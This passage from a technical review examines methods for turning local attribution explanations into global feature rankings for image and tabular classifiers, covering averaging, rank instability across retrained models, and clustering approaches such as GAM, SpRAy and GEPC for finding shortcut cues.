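However, the test probably makes the average look better than it is, because the researchers tested the rankings on the same documents they had used to compute them. A word that occurs in only one document has an average equal to its weight in that document, so for rare words the "global" ranking partly repeats the local explanation. Testing on new documents would have been fairer.

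The result also conflicts with the later study of Anchors by Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld, where the average did worst and SP-LIME's rule did about as well as the best rule. The results may differ because deleting a short list of rare words changes few documents, whereas van der Linden and colleagues removed words from every document.

The finding applies only partly to images. If every photograph shows every region and every region has a nonzero score, summing and averaging the scores rank the regions in the same order, because the average divides every total by the same number. So LIME's failure on text isn't evidence that mean attribution misranks the eyes and the nose. The two rules differ only for regions, such as glasses and watermarks, that are sometimes missing or score zero.

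The problem with multiple classes does apply here. In a two-class model, evidence against one class is evidence for the other. With 20 topics or 1,000 kinds of object, a local explanation usually covers only the predicted class. A region may matter a lot for some classes and little for others, and a single ranking for the whole dataset won't show this.

### What averaging leaves out

Tabular data largely avoid the problem of missing features, because each row normally has a value in every column. Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021), in *Summarize with Caution*, argue that averaging absolute attributions can still mislead people. A few extreme scores can raise the average a lot, and a low average can hide a feature that matters greatly for a small group, such as older patients. They compare the average with three other ways of ranking features by their SHAP values:

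- The **range** is the difference between a feature's highest and lowest scores.
- The **typical range** is the difference between its 95th and 5th percentiles, which leaves out the most extreme scores.
- The **frequency in the top three** is the top-k count with k = 3, as a share of all rows.

One model used 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year. Capital gain ranked third by average score, but it was among the top three features for only 20% of people. Hours worked per week had a lower average (0.43 compared with 0.73) but was in the top three for 34%. Capital loss ranked eighth by average but second by range, because a few people had unusually large losses.

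These alternatives could help an auditor of an image model look for rare shortcuts. Suppose a watermark scores 0.80 in one photograph out of 100 and zero in the rest. Its average is only 0.008 and its typical range is zero, but its range is 0.80. If ten photographs had the watermark, the typical range would also be 0.80, while the average would be only 0.08. However, a single faulty explanation can raise the range just as much as the watermark does.

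Okeson and colleagues also studied how developers use these rankings. All ten developers in their preliminary interviews used the ranking by average absolute score in their work. Seven of them took part in the main study, where they first saw a model with the usual ranking and then saw all four rankings together. Each time, the researchers asked them what the model had learned, how they would explain it to a non-developer, and what they would do next to debug it.

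Three of the seven looked for features that ranked high on several lists and became more confident about those features. Five looked into the disagreements. One of them noticed that capital gain ranked high by average but not by frequency in the top three, and worked out that outliers were responsible. Another, working with a health dataset, found patients with an implausibly low recorded diastolic blood pressure, below 20.

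Seeing four rankings also made participants less sure of their earlier answers. One said they were "not sure which one to trust". The most common complaint was that comparing the lists would take too long.

Okeson and colleagues wanted to reduce confidence in the simple ranking, and they treat the added uncertainty as a success. That seems reasonable, but they didn't measure whether participants came to understand the model more accurately. All participants also saw the usual ranking first, and they generally followed the researchers' suggestions for how to use each list.

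Agreement between the four lists is also weaker evidence than it looks, because all four summarise the same SHAP values and so share any error in them.

### Testing combined scores on images

In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) compared several methods for image classifiers against a measured effect. They scored concepts such as "smiling" or "blond hair", which are similar to named regions but can also be colours or textures.

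To get what they call the ground truth, they painted over a concept in black in each of 100 photographs that contained it, and averaged how far the probability of a class fell. For CelebA, they used existing outlines of face parts to score 26 concepts for two classes, "attractive" and "male". For COCO-Stuff, which shows everyday objects and scenes, they used software to find 103 concepts and scored them for 20 classes.

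Their own method, Hide and Seek, works in a similar way without the outlines:

1. It uses SigLIP, a model that can compare images with text, to find the 50 images that best match the concept.
2. In each image, it selects the square patches that match the concept unusually well, typically about 7% of them.
3. It hides those patches, choosing from seven kinds of filling, such as blur or a flat colour.
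4. The fall in the class's probability is the local score for that image.
5. The global score is the average of the local scores divided by their standard deviation.

Dividing by the standard deviation in the last step can change the order of concepts. If hiding glasses lowers the probability by 0.30 on average with a standard deviation of 0.30, their global score is 1. If hiding a smile lowers it by 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the smile scores 2 and ranks higher. Tokas and colleagues divide in order to penalize unreliable scores, but this also penalizes a concept that really does matter much more in some photographs than in others.

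They compared Hide and Seek with two existing methods. TCAV finds a direction in the network's internal numbers that represents a concept and measures how sensitive the output is to that direction. It can do this for single images, although Tokas and colleagues don't say how they combined the results into a global score. PCBM trains a simpler model to imitate the original one using concepts, then reads the importance of each concept from the simpler model's weights. It produces no local scores. The table gives the Spearman correlation with the ground truth for three networks on each dataset:

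| Method | Has local scores | CelebA: ResNet-18 | CelebA: ViT | CelebA: ConvNeXt | COCO-Stuff: ResNet-18 | COCO-Stuff: ViT | COCO-Stuff: ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide and Seek | Yes | 0.615 | 0.507 | 0.421 | 0.315 | 0.342 | 0.257 |
| TCAV | Yes | 0.319 | 0.213 | 0.192 | 0.030 | 0.085 | 0.117 |
| PCBM (ResNet-18) | No | 0.180 | 0.164 | 0.258 | 0.058 | 0.018 | 0.059 |
| PCBM (SigLIP) | No | 0.208 | 0.197 | 0.291 | 0.163 | 0.211 | 0.214 |
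| PCBM (CLIP) | No | 0.149 | 0.142 | 0.201 | 0.168 | 0.199 | 0.214 |

Hide and Seek comes first in every column. TCAV also starts from local scores but did worse than two of the PCBM versions on COCO-Stuff, so starting from local scores isn't enough to do well. Hide and Seek's advantage probably comes from measuring the change in the output directly.

The ground truth also works this way, as Tokas and colleagues acknowledge, so the correlations are quite low. If the two sets of scores are roughly bell-shaped, a correlation of 0.615 means that two randomly chosen concepts are in the right order about 72% of the time, and a correlation of 0.257 means about 59%. Guessing would give 50%. For COCO-Stuff, errors in the ground truth may explain some of the low correlation, because the software that located the concepts was imperfect.

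The result also depends on choices unrelated to the model under test. Replacing SigLIP with CLIP, a similar model, lowered the correlation for ResNet-18 on CelebA from 0.615 to 0.237 with the same settings, which is below TCAV's result. Using images from UTKFace, another face dataset, gave 0.463, partly because its close crops often cut off hair and necks. Tokas and colleagues chose settings such as the number of images by which gave the highest correlation with the ground truth, so the reported figures are probably somewhat too high.

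They ran a second test to address the worry about similarity. They added a coloured block to a growing share of the training images, with a different colour for each class, so that networks could rely on the block instead of real concepts. The average size of Hide and Seek's concept scores fell as this reliance grew, with a correlation of 0.85 on CelebA and 0.82 on COCO-Stuff. No other method had positive correlations on both datasets. This is useful evidence about the overall size of the scores, but it doesn't test their order, so a method could pass even if it ranked all 26 face concepts wrongly.

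None of these tests converts scores to ranks within each image, so they don't show how well the Borda count or the median rank would perform. The ground truth is itself an average of local effects, so comparing against it can't show whether an average is the right summary when photographs differ.

### When two regions carry the same information

Hiding one thing at a time can also miss the effect of hiding several things together. Tokas and colleagues tested a model that finds crop fields using two satellite images of the same place, one from the planting season and one from the harvest season. Hiding areas of "complex cultivation" in either image alone had almost no effect on the output, but hiding them in both had a large effect.

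Tokas and colleagues think the model has learned that these areas look different in the two seasons. A simpler possibility is that either image is enough evidence by itself. Similarly, if either of a person's eyes were enough evidence for a model, hiding them one at a time would make both look unimportant, even if the model relied heavily on having at least one.

Redundant features also cause trouble when developers retrain a model, because the new version may use the other feature more. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking can then have all three of these properties:

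- **Faithful:** if a model has a higher global attribution for one feature than for another, the ranking puts that feature higher.
- **Stable:** the same ranking applies to every model that the training procedure can produce.
- **Complete:** for any two features, the ranking puts one above the other, with no ties.

To prove this, suppose training sometimes produces a model with a higher attribution for the eyes than for the nose, and sometimes one with the reverse. A complete ranking has to put one first, say the eyes. If the ranking is also stable, it stays the same for the second model, so it isn't faithful to that model. Putting the nose first would make the ranking unfaithful to the first model.

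The proof needs only two models that rank the features differently. The paper argues that such models will exist when the features are collinear, meaning that their values rise and fall together, and also interchangeable for the task. Swapping the features' roles in one model would then give an equally accurate model with the opposite order.

The paper's definition of "faithful" is narrower than usual. It requires the ranking to match the model's attributions, whether or not those attributions match what the model uses. The theorem doesn't rule out ranking the features of one particular model. An auditor of a finished face-verification system can give up stability in this sense and still describe that system. The theorem matters more for a claim about all models trained in a certain way, or for a company that retrains its model every month.

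### How often does retraining change the order?

*The Attribution Impossibility* measures this mainly on tabular data. One dataset describes breast tumours with 30 features, which make 435 pairs. The paper calls a pair unstable if its order reverses more than 10% of the time:

| What varied | Unstable pairs |
|---|---|
| 50 boosted-tree models, with different training and test data | 162 (37%) |
| 50 boosted-tree models, with the same training and test data | 102 (23%) |
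| 20 neural networks | 380 (87%) |
| KernelSHAP's random sampling only, for one neural network | 47 (11%) |

The last row shows that noise in the explanation method accounts for only a small part of the neural networks' instability. The difference between the first two rows shows that some of the boosted trees' instability came from changing the data.

The most extreme pair was a tumour's "worst perimeter" and "worst area", which have a correlation of 0.98. Their order reversed 48% of the time for boosted trees and 40% for neural networks. The maximum is 50%, so the order for boosted trees was close to random.

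A boosted-tree model adds small decision trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of the previous ones. If the first tree uses perimeter, it captures most of the information that perimeter and area share, so later trees gain less from using area. With a different random start, the model can favour area instead.

High correlation isn't enough to cause this. Two other tumour features had a correlation of 0.82, but their order reversed only 2% of the time because one clearly mattered more. In simulations with correlations of 0.5 and 0.7, reversals disappeared once the features' true effects were 1.1 and 0.9. At a correlation of 0.9, one table gives a reversal rate of 48% for the same effects and another gives zero, so it is unclear how large the difference in effects has to be to prevent reversals.

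### Does this apply to neighbouring regions of an image?

Two regions are similar in the way that matters most here if a model could use one in place of the other and be just as accurate. The two eyes are probably the best candidates, especially if the training photographs include mirrored copies. Neighbouring regions often have similar colours, but this matters less. For example, an eye and the cheek below it have related lighting and skin tone but provide different information about who the person is.

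The paper's general argument also assumes that swapping two features in one model gives another model that the same training could produce. This is reasonable for columns in a table but doubtful for a convolutional network, which applies the same filters across the whole image and depends on which pixels are adjacent. Swapping the eyes and the mouth would break up the patterns the network has learned to detect.

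So the theorem doesn't prove that face regions must change places after retraining. But its simpler version still applies if two retrained networks rank the regions differently. Achara and colleagues could check for such differences directly, using the 100 models of each type they trained for OSCAR.

The paper's remark about local explanations also needs care when the theorem is applied to images. According to the remark, if global rankings change when the model is retrained, the rankings for individual inputs are on average at least as unstable. Part of the reasoning is sound, because an average over many inputs varies less from model to model than the individual scores typically do. But whether two features change places also depends on the gap between their scores. The remark assumes that averaging leaves this gap unchanged, which is often false.

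In the earlier example, half the portraits score eyes 0.8 and mouth 0.2, and the other half score the reverse. If retraining moves each score by about 0.02, the order within each portrait will almost never change. But both regions average 0.5 across the portraits, so tiny changes determine which ranks first overall. An unstable global ranking is therefore not evidence that the local explanations are unstable.

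### Averaging over models and reporting ties

The paper's remedy is to train several models with different random seeds, compute each model's global attributions, and average them. It calls this DASH. A simulation with ten features compared it with other approaches, using 40 pairs of correlated features. The table shows how often their order reversed:

| Approach | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.7 | Correlation 0.9 | Pairs ranked |
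|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 16.0% | 16.4% | 18.7% | 40 |
| One model, with its explanations resampled | 16.2% | 16.1% | 18.8% | 40 |
| Average over 25 models | 3.8% | 3.1% | 3.7% | 40 |
| No order if the confidence intervals overlap | 0.2% | 0.8% | 3.1% | About 22 |

Resampling the explanations of one model didn't help, because they all describe the same model. Similarly, explaining thousands more photographs would give a more precise ranking for one face model but wouldn't show whether the next model would have the same ranking. The last approach had the fewest reversals, but it left almost half of the pairs unordered.

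The number of models needed depends on how close the two features are. To bring reversals down to 5%, the paper gives this formula:

number of models = 2.71 × (σ/Δ)²

Here Δ is the average gap between the two features, and σ is the standard deviation of that gap across retrained models. For tumour perimeter and area, the gap is about 0.15 standard deviations, so the formula gives about 120 models.

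The paper also reports that reversals for this pair fell from 45% with one model to 30% with averages of 25 models and to zero with averages of 50. The zero is misleading because the experiment had only 50 models in total, so every average of 50 presumably used the same models and gave the same ranking. Based on the estimated gap, averages of 50 new models would still put two features this close in the wrong order about 14% of the time.

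If two features are equally important, averaging over more models can't determine their order, so averaging needs a rule for declaring ties. The paper treats two features as tied if their average gap is less than 1.96 standard errors, so that chance could plausibly explain it.

Ties can be awkward to report because the eyes may tie with the nose and the nose with the mouth, even though the eyes are clearly ahead of the mouth. Giving each region a range of possible ranks, as Neuhof and Benjamini suggest, handles this better than dividing the regions into tied groups.

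A developer could average the models' outputs and explain the combined model instead of averaging explanations. For exact Shapley values and Integrated Gradients, the two approaches give the same signed scores for each image if both use the same output and baseline. The results can differ when researchers drop the signs. If the eyes score 0.30 in one model and −0.30 in another, the average size is 0.30, but the eyes score zero in the combined model. That score is correct for the combined model, even though both original models respond to the eyes.

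Both approaches require training many models, which takes little computation for a table of 569 tumours but could take a great deal for a large image network. The paper suggests starting with five models and training more only if some pairs remain uncertain, which it estimates would take about 12 models on average. A company that uses the combined model also has to run every network in it for each prediction, unless it trains a single network to imitate them.

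DASH leaves the original model in use, but DASH's ranking describes a typical model from the same training process. If the deployed model relies unusually heavily on the background, the average could hide this. For debugging a deployed model, the paper recommends reporting the average ranking alongside that model's own scores and a warning about which features change rank after retraining.

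## Does grouping images first give a more reliable explanation?

When a dataset mixes several kinds of image, one combined ranking may describe none of them. One remedy is to group the images that the model treats alike and explain each group separately. The five portraits would then have two explanations, "eyes, nose, mouth" for 60% of them and "nose, mouth, eyes" for the other 40%. A different mix of portraits would change the percentages but not the two orders, and the mean, the median rank, Borda and Kemeny would all give the same order within each group. Finding the groups is hard, because photographs aren't labelled by which features the model used.

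### Grouping the rankings

Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues (2019), in *Global Explanations of Neural Networks*, group attributions with a method called Global Attribution Mapping (GAM):

1. They drop the signs of each attribution's scores and divide by the total, so every score becomes a share.
2. They calculate a distance between every two attributions, using both the order of the features and their shares.
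3. They pick K attributions at random as centres, called medoids, and assign every other attribution to the nearest one. The new medoid of each group is the member with the smallest total distance to the rest. They repeat this until the groups settle.
4. They report each medoid's shares and the number of attributions in its group.

One of their two distances is a weighted version of Kendall's tau:

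D = Σ w(i) × w(j), summed over the pairs of features that the two attributions put in opposite orders

Here w(i) is feature i's share in one attribution multiplied by its share in the other. Between the two kinds of portrait, w is 0.04 for the eyes, 0.175 for the nose and 0.10 for the mouth. The eyes switch order with both the nose and the mouth, so D is 0.04 × 0.175 + 0.04 × 0.10, or 0.011. The distance between portraits of the same kind is zero, so the best division into two groups separates the kinds exactly. The other distance, based on Spearman's correlation, takes less computation when there are many features.

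A medoid is the actual attribution for one of the inputs, so the summary always fits at least that input. But the Borda order didn't match any of the five portraits.

But because the formula as written multiplies the shares, it can put two opposite explanations much closer together than two that each weight the features almost equally. Suppose one attribution gives the eyes 0.99 and the mouth 0.01, and another gives the reverse. Each w is then about 0.01, and D is only 0.0001. For shares of 0.55 and 0.45 and their reverse, D is 0.061, about 600 times larger. The Spearman version has the same problem to a lesser degree. Adding up the differences between the shares would avoid it.

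Ibrahim and colleagues suggest starting with the silhouette score to choose K, the number of groups. This score compares each attribution's distance from its own group with its distance from the nearest other group.

GAM was tested on tabular data. In one synthetic dataset, feature A was the only useful feature for half of the rows, and feature B was the only useful one for the other half. Using LIME explanations of 2,000 test rows, GAM placed 953 rows in a group that relied on A and 1,047 in a group that relied on B. When A was the useful feature for 75% of the rows, GAM placed 72% of the rows in the group that relied on A.

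Integrated Gradients split the rows much less accurately, with 610 relying on A and 1,390 on B, apparently for the evenly divided data. Ibrahim and colleagues say the group sizes varied greatly with the choice of baseline. With DeepLIFT, the importance scores varied greatly too. The percentages beside each group may therefore reflect the attribution method as much as the model.

GAM divided 1,000 attributions for a real mushroom dataset into three groups. With DeepLIFT, on average eight of the top ten features were the same in all three. Ibrahim and colleagues treat this overlap as reassuring, but it may also mean that three groups were unnecessary. In a survey of 55 credit-modelling practitioners, almost equal numbers preferred GAM, preferred SP-LIME and had no preference.

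Ibrahim and colleagues excluded images because a single input, such as one pixel, means nothing to a person, while a column in a table has a fixed meaning. Aligned regions mostly remove this obstacle. Doh and colleagues could run GAM on their 200 portraits without computing any new attributions.

### Grouping the heatmaps

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, avoid named regions altogether. Their method, Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), groups whole heatmaps:

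1. They make a heatmap for each image with layer-wise relevance propagation, the family of methods that LRP-Z belongs to.
2. They shrink all the heatmaps to the same size, such as 20 × 20.
3. They link each heatmap to its nearest neighbours, which produces a network of similar heatmaps.
4. They calculate the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes these links. The number of eigenvalues equal to zero is the number of completely separate groups. Real groups usually have a few links between them, so the researchers look for several values near zero followed by a jump.
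5. They cluster the heatmaps, and a person inspects the groups.

The researchers tested SpRAy on photographs of horses from PASCAL VOC, using an older type of classifier that isn't a neural network. SpRAy found four groups. In one, the classifier relied on the horse and rider, and in another on hurdles and other riding scenery. In the other two, it relied on a photographer's source tag, with portrait-format pictures in one group and landscape-format pictures in the other. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, the prediction changed from "car" to "horse".

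SpRAy also found that a neural network was recognising aeroplanes partly from the padding that the researchers had added to make pictures square. People had missed this shortcut when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes. Replacing the padding with random noise lowered the network's score for "aeroplane", which confirmed that the network was using it. Finding a shortcut that nobody had suspected is an advantage over Segment Attribution Tables, where the researchers told the software to look for watermarks.

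Hinns and Martens warned, with SpRAy in mind, that images with a watermark in different corners would end up in several groups. The horse result is a mild case of this. One kind of tag produced two groups, probably because resizing portrait and landscape pictures to the same square put the tag in different places. The problem would be worse with a tag that could appear in any corner. If 20 out of 100 photographs had one, each corner's group would have about five members, which may be too few to notice.

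Attributions from a later layer of the network should depend less on position, because later layers tend to represent patterns such as "watermark" more directly. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, applied SpRAy to attributions from a later layer. But their own watermark was always in the bottom right corner, so they didn't test whether this solves the problem of position.

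### Does SpRAy find groups that are known to exist?

Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy on image sets where they knew which images contained a misleading cue. Most sets had 1,000 images. In the versions below, the cue matched the correct answer in 98% of each class, leaving ten exceptions per class. An ideal result would be two small groups of ten:

| Images | Misleading cue | Size of the small groups found | Members that belonged there |
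|---|---|---|---|
| Red squares | Background brightness | 10 and 11 | 100% and 82% |
| Smiling faces | Boldness of a watermark | 30 and 12 | 20% and 58% |
| Blond hair | Gender | No usable groups | |

Delzer and Bender got labels good enough for their later experiments in only five of the nine dataset versions. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so they tried many settings and drew the groups by hand on two-dimensional plots. They doubt that someone who didn't already know about the cue could have done the same.

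Even the number of groups was unclear. UMAP plots tended to split the largest group into several pieces, while t-SNE plots often showed a smooth spread with no clear borders.

In the hair pictures, SpRAy often grouped people by background colour instead of gender. Delzer and Bender count this as unsatisfactory, but they suggest that background colour happened to be linked to hair colour in their small sample. The network may therefore have used background colour, in which case the grouping wasn't a mistake. Still, an auditor looking for a gender shortcut wouldn't have found one.

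These tests were difficult because each class had only ten exceptions. But grouping would help most with rare shortcuts, because a single combined ranking hides them.

### Turning explanations into a short list of rules

Rathore and Tadepalli (2025), in *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence*, group images by which named parts are enough for the model to recognise them. Their method, GEPC, needs part labels on only some of the images. For birds and cars, they labelled a random 15% of each class.

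To label a new image, GEPC cuts it into superpixels and finds a labelled image that looks similar, ideally with the object facing the same way. It then uses the network's internal values to match the centre of each superpixel to a point in the labelled image, and checks that the matches fit together geometrically. Each superpixel takes the label of the point it matches, such as "beak".

On 158 classes that already had part labels, this gave the right label to 84.28% of superpixels on average. That is good for one superpixel, but a rule that depends on several is more likely to include a wrong label. If the errors were independent, three superpixels would all have the right label only about 60% of the time.

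The local explanations are minimal sufficient explanations, which Shitole and colleagues developed. Each one is a set of superpixels that keeps at least 90% of the model's original score for the class when everything else is blurred, and no smaller part of it can do the same. GEPC finds as many of these sets as it can with a beam search, which keeps a few promising candidates at each step instead of trying every combination.

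This helps with the earlier example of a fox that a model can recognise from either its ears or its muzzle. GEPC can keep both explanations and then use whichever explains more photographs.

After replacing superpixels with part names, GEPC chooses its rules by greedy set cover. It picks the set of parts that explains the most images, removes those images, and repeats with the rest. The result is a list of rules, such as "head and beak, or wings and tail", with the share of images that each rule explains.

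Those shares can change a lot when the totals change slightly. Suppose head and beak are enough for 51 images, wings and tail are enough for 50, and 40 images are in both sets. The list would put head and beak first with 51 images, and wings and tail second with the remaining 10. If the totals were 50 and 51 instead, wings and tail would come first with 51, and head and beak would drop to 10.

Rathore and Tadepalli made rules from 70% of the images in each class and checked how many of the other 30% the rules covered. They chart the results for selected classes but don't give an overall figure. They also tried rules about position, such as "head above body". For birds and cars, these covered more images than the rules about parts did, but for ImageNet they did not.

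Coverage is only weak evidence that a rule describes the class, because "head and wings" could cover nearly every photograph of several bird species. Rathore and Tadepalli acknowledge that the same explanation might hold for more than one class.

### Choosing a few explanations to stand for the rest

Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025), in *EXPLAINREDUCE*, group inputs by which simple model predicts them best. They start with hundreds of local explanations, each a simple model that imitates the original model near a single input. They then choose a few, called proxies, so that as many inputs as possible have at least one proxy that closely predicts the original model's output. Other versions minimise the average error or balance the two goals.

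The proxies are selected greedily, with the same 63% guarantee as SP-LIME. For a fixed number of proxies, the selection covers at least 63% as many inputs as the best possible selection would. This guarantee applies only to the inputs used to make the selection.

Seppäläinen and colleagues tested the method on twelve datasets, none of which contained images. About five proxies often imitated the original model as well as a full set of 500 local explanations did. But on census data about people's incomes, a single linear model had a lower error on new people than the full set of local models, so using several explanations isn't always an improvement.

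The method works because local explanations are often interchangeable. Seppäläinen and colleagues observed that many different local models can predict the same input almost equally well. This makes it easier to shrink the set, but it probably also means that several quite different sets of five would do equally well. A second sample could then produce different proxies and groups, and the researcher might not notice because accuracy would not drop.

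This would need some adaptation for photographs. A LIME explanation of a portrait predicts the output based on which parts are visible, so it would predict the same output for every complete portrait.

Amoukou and Brunel (2025) argue in *Regional Explanations* that both LIME and Shapley values can give credit to a feature that neither affects the output nor is statistically related to any feature that does. They say this can happen even when the calculation is exact and the features are independent. Grouping such attributions would carry the error into every group.

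Amoukou and Brunel's alternative, R-LOCO, divides the possible inputs into groups where similar features matter, then applies a global attribution method within each group. Each input gets its explanation from its group. They say this is more faithful and avoids the instability of local explanations. It should help with similar inputs in the same group, but two similar inputs on opposite sides of a border could still get different explanations.

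### What do smaller groups cost?

Every extra group leaves fewer images in the others, which makes each ranking less repeatable. In the earlier example, where 60% of images rank the eyes above the nose, the chance of a wrong majority was about 2% with 101 images and 15% with 25. If four groups of 25 are all drawn from images with that same 60% split, the chance that at least one group gets the wrong order is almost 50%. Readers would then see a difference between groups that doesn't exist.

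Grouping is worth this drawback if the rankings within a group agree much more closely. When 90% of a group ranks the eyes above the nose, a sample of five images gives the wrong order less than 1% of the time. A small group of very similar explanations can therefore be more reliable than a large mixed one.

Rare groups still need large datasets. If a shortcut affects 1% of photographs, a sample of 200 will contain about two affected photographs, and collecting 25 would take a sample of about 2,500.

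The number of groups is also partly a matter of judgement. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019), which extends SpRAy to larger datasets, calls this choice a "critical decision". Ibrahim and colleagues present it as an advantage, because a user can ask for more or less detail. But two auditors who choose different levels of detail can report different explanations of the same model.

### Has anyone measured whether the groups are stable?

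GAM's closest evidence on this question is a test on measurements of iris flowers. The silhouette score was highest for three groups, at 0.95, compared with 0.65 for two and 0.78 for four. The three groups matched the three species except for one flower. Ibrahim and colleagues say the groups "appeared stable" over many iterations, although some flowers near a border changed groups. They don't quantify this stability or describe repeating the test with other flowers.

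The checks on the other methods test different things. Lapuschkin and colleagues got similar results when they shrank the heatmaps to 5 × 5, 10 × 10 or 50 × 50, so the groups don't depend much on this setting. Delzer and Bender measured whether the groups were correct. Rathore and Tadepalli tested whether rules from one set of images cover other images, but not whether the other images would have produced the same rules. Seppäläinen and colleagues report a measure called instability, but it is the error a local model makes on an input's five nearest neighbours.

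A direct test would be easy with GAM. A researcher could divide the images into two halves, find the medoids in each, and use each set of medoids to group a third set of images. The researcher would then measure the share of image pairs on which the two groupings agree, either by putting both images in the same group or by separating them. Two unrelated groupings that each split the images into equal halves would agree on about 50% of pairs.

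Even a perfect score wouldn't prove that the groups are real. Suppose a model relies equally on the eyes and the nose, and LIME's random sampling determines which ranks first in each portrait. Clustering would produce an "eyes first" group and a "nose first" group, each with perfect agreement about that pair. Another sample of portraits would produce the same two groups. Explaining the same portraits again with new random masks would reveal the problem, because about half would change groups.

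That check wouldn't catch an attribution method that makes the same mistake every time. To catch one, researchers need to alter the images, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the source tag and the padding. If the groups are real, hiding the eyes should change the output more for new portraits in the "eyes first" group than for new portraits in the other group.
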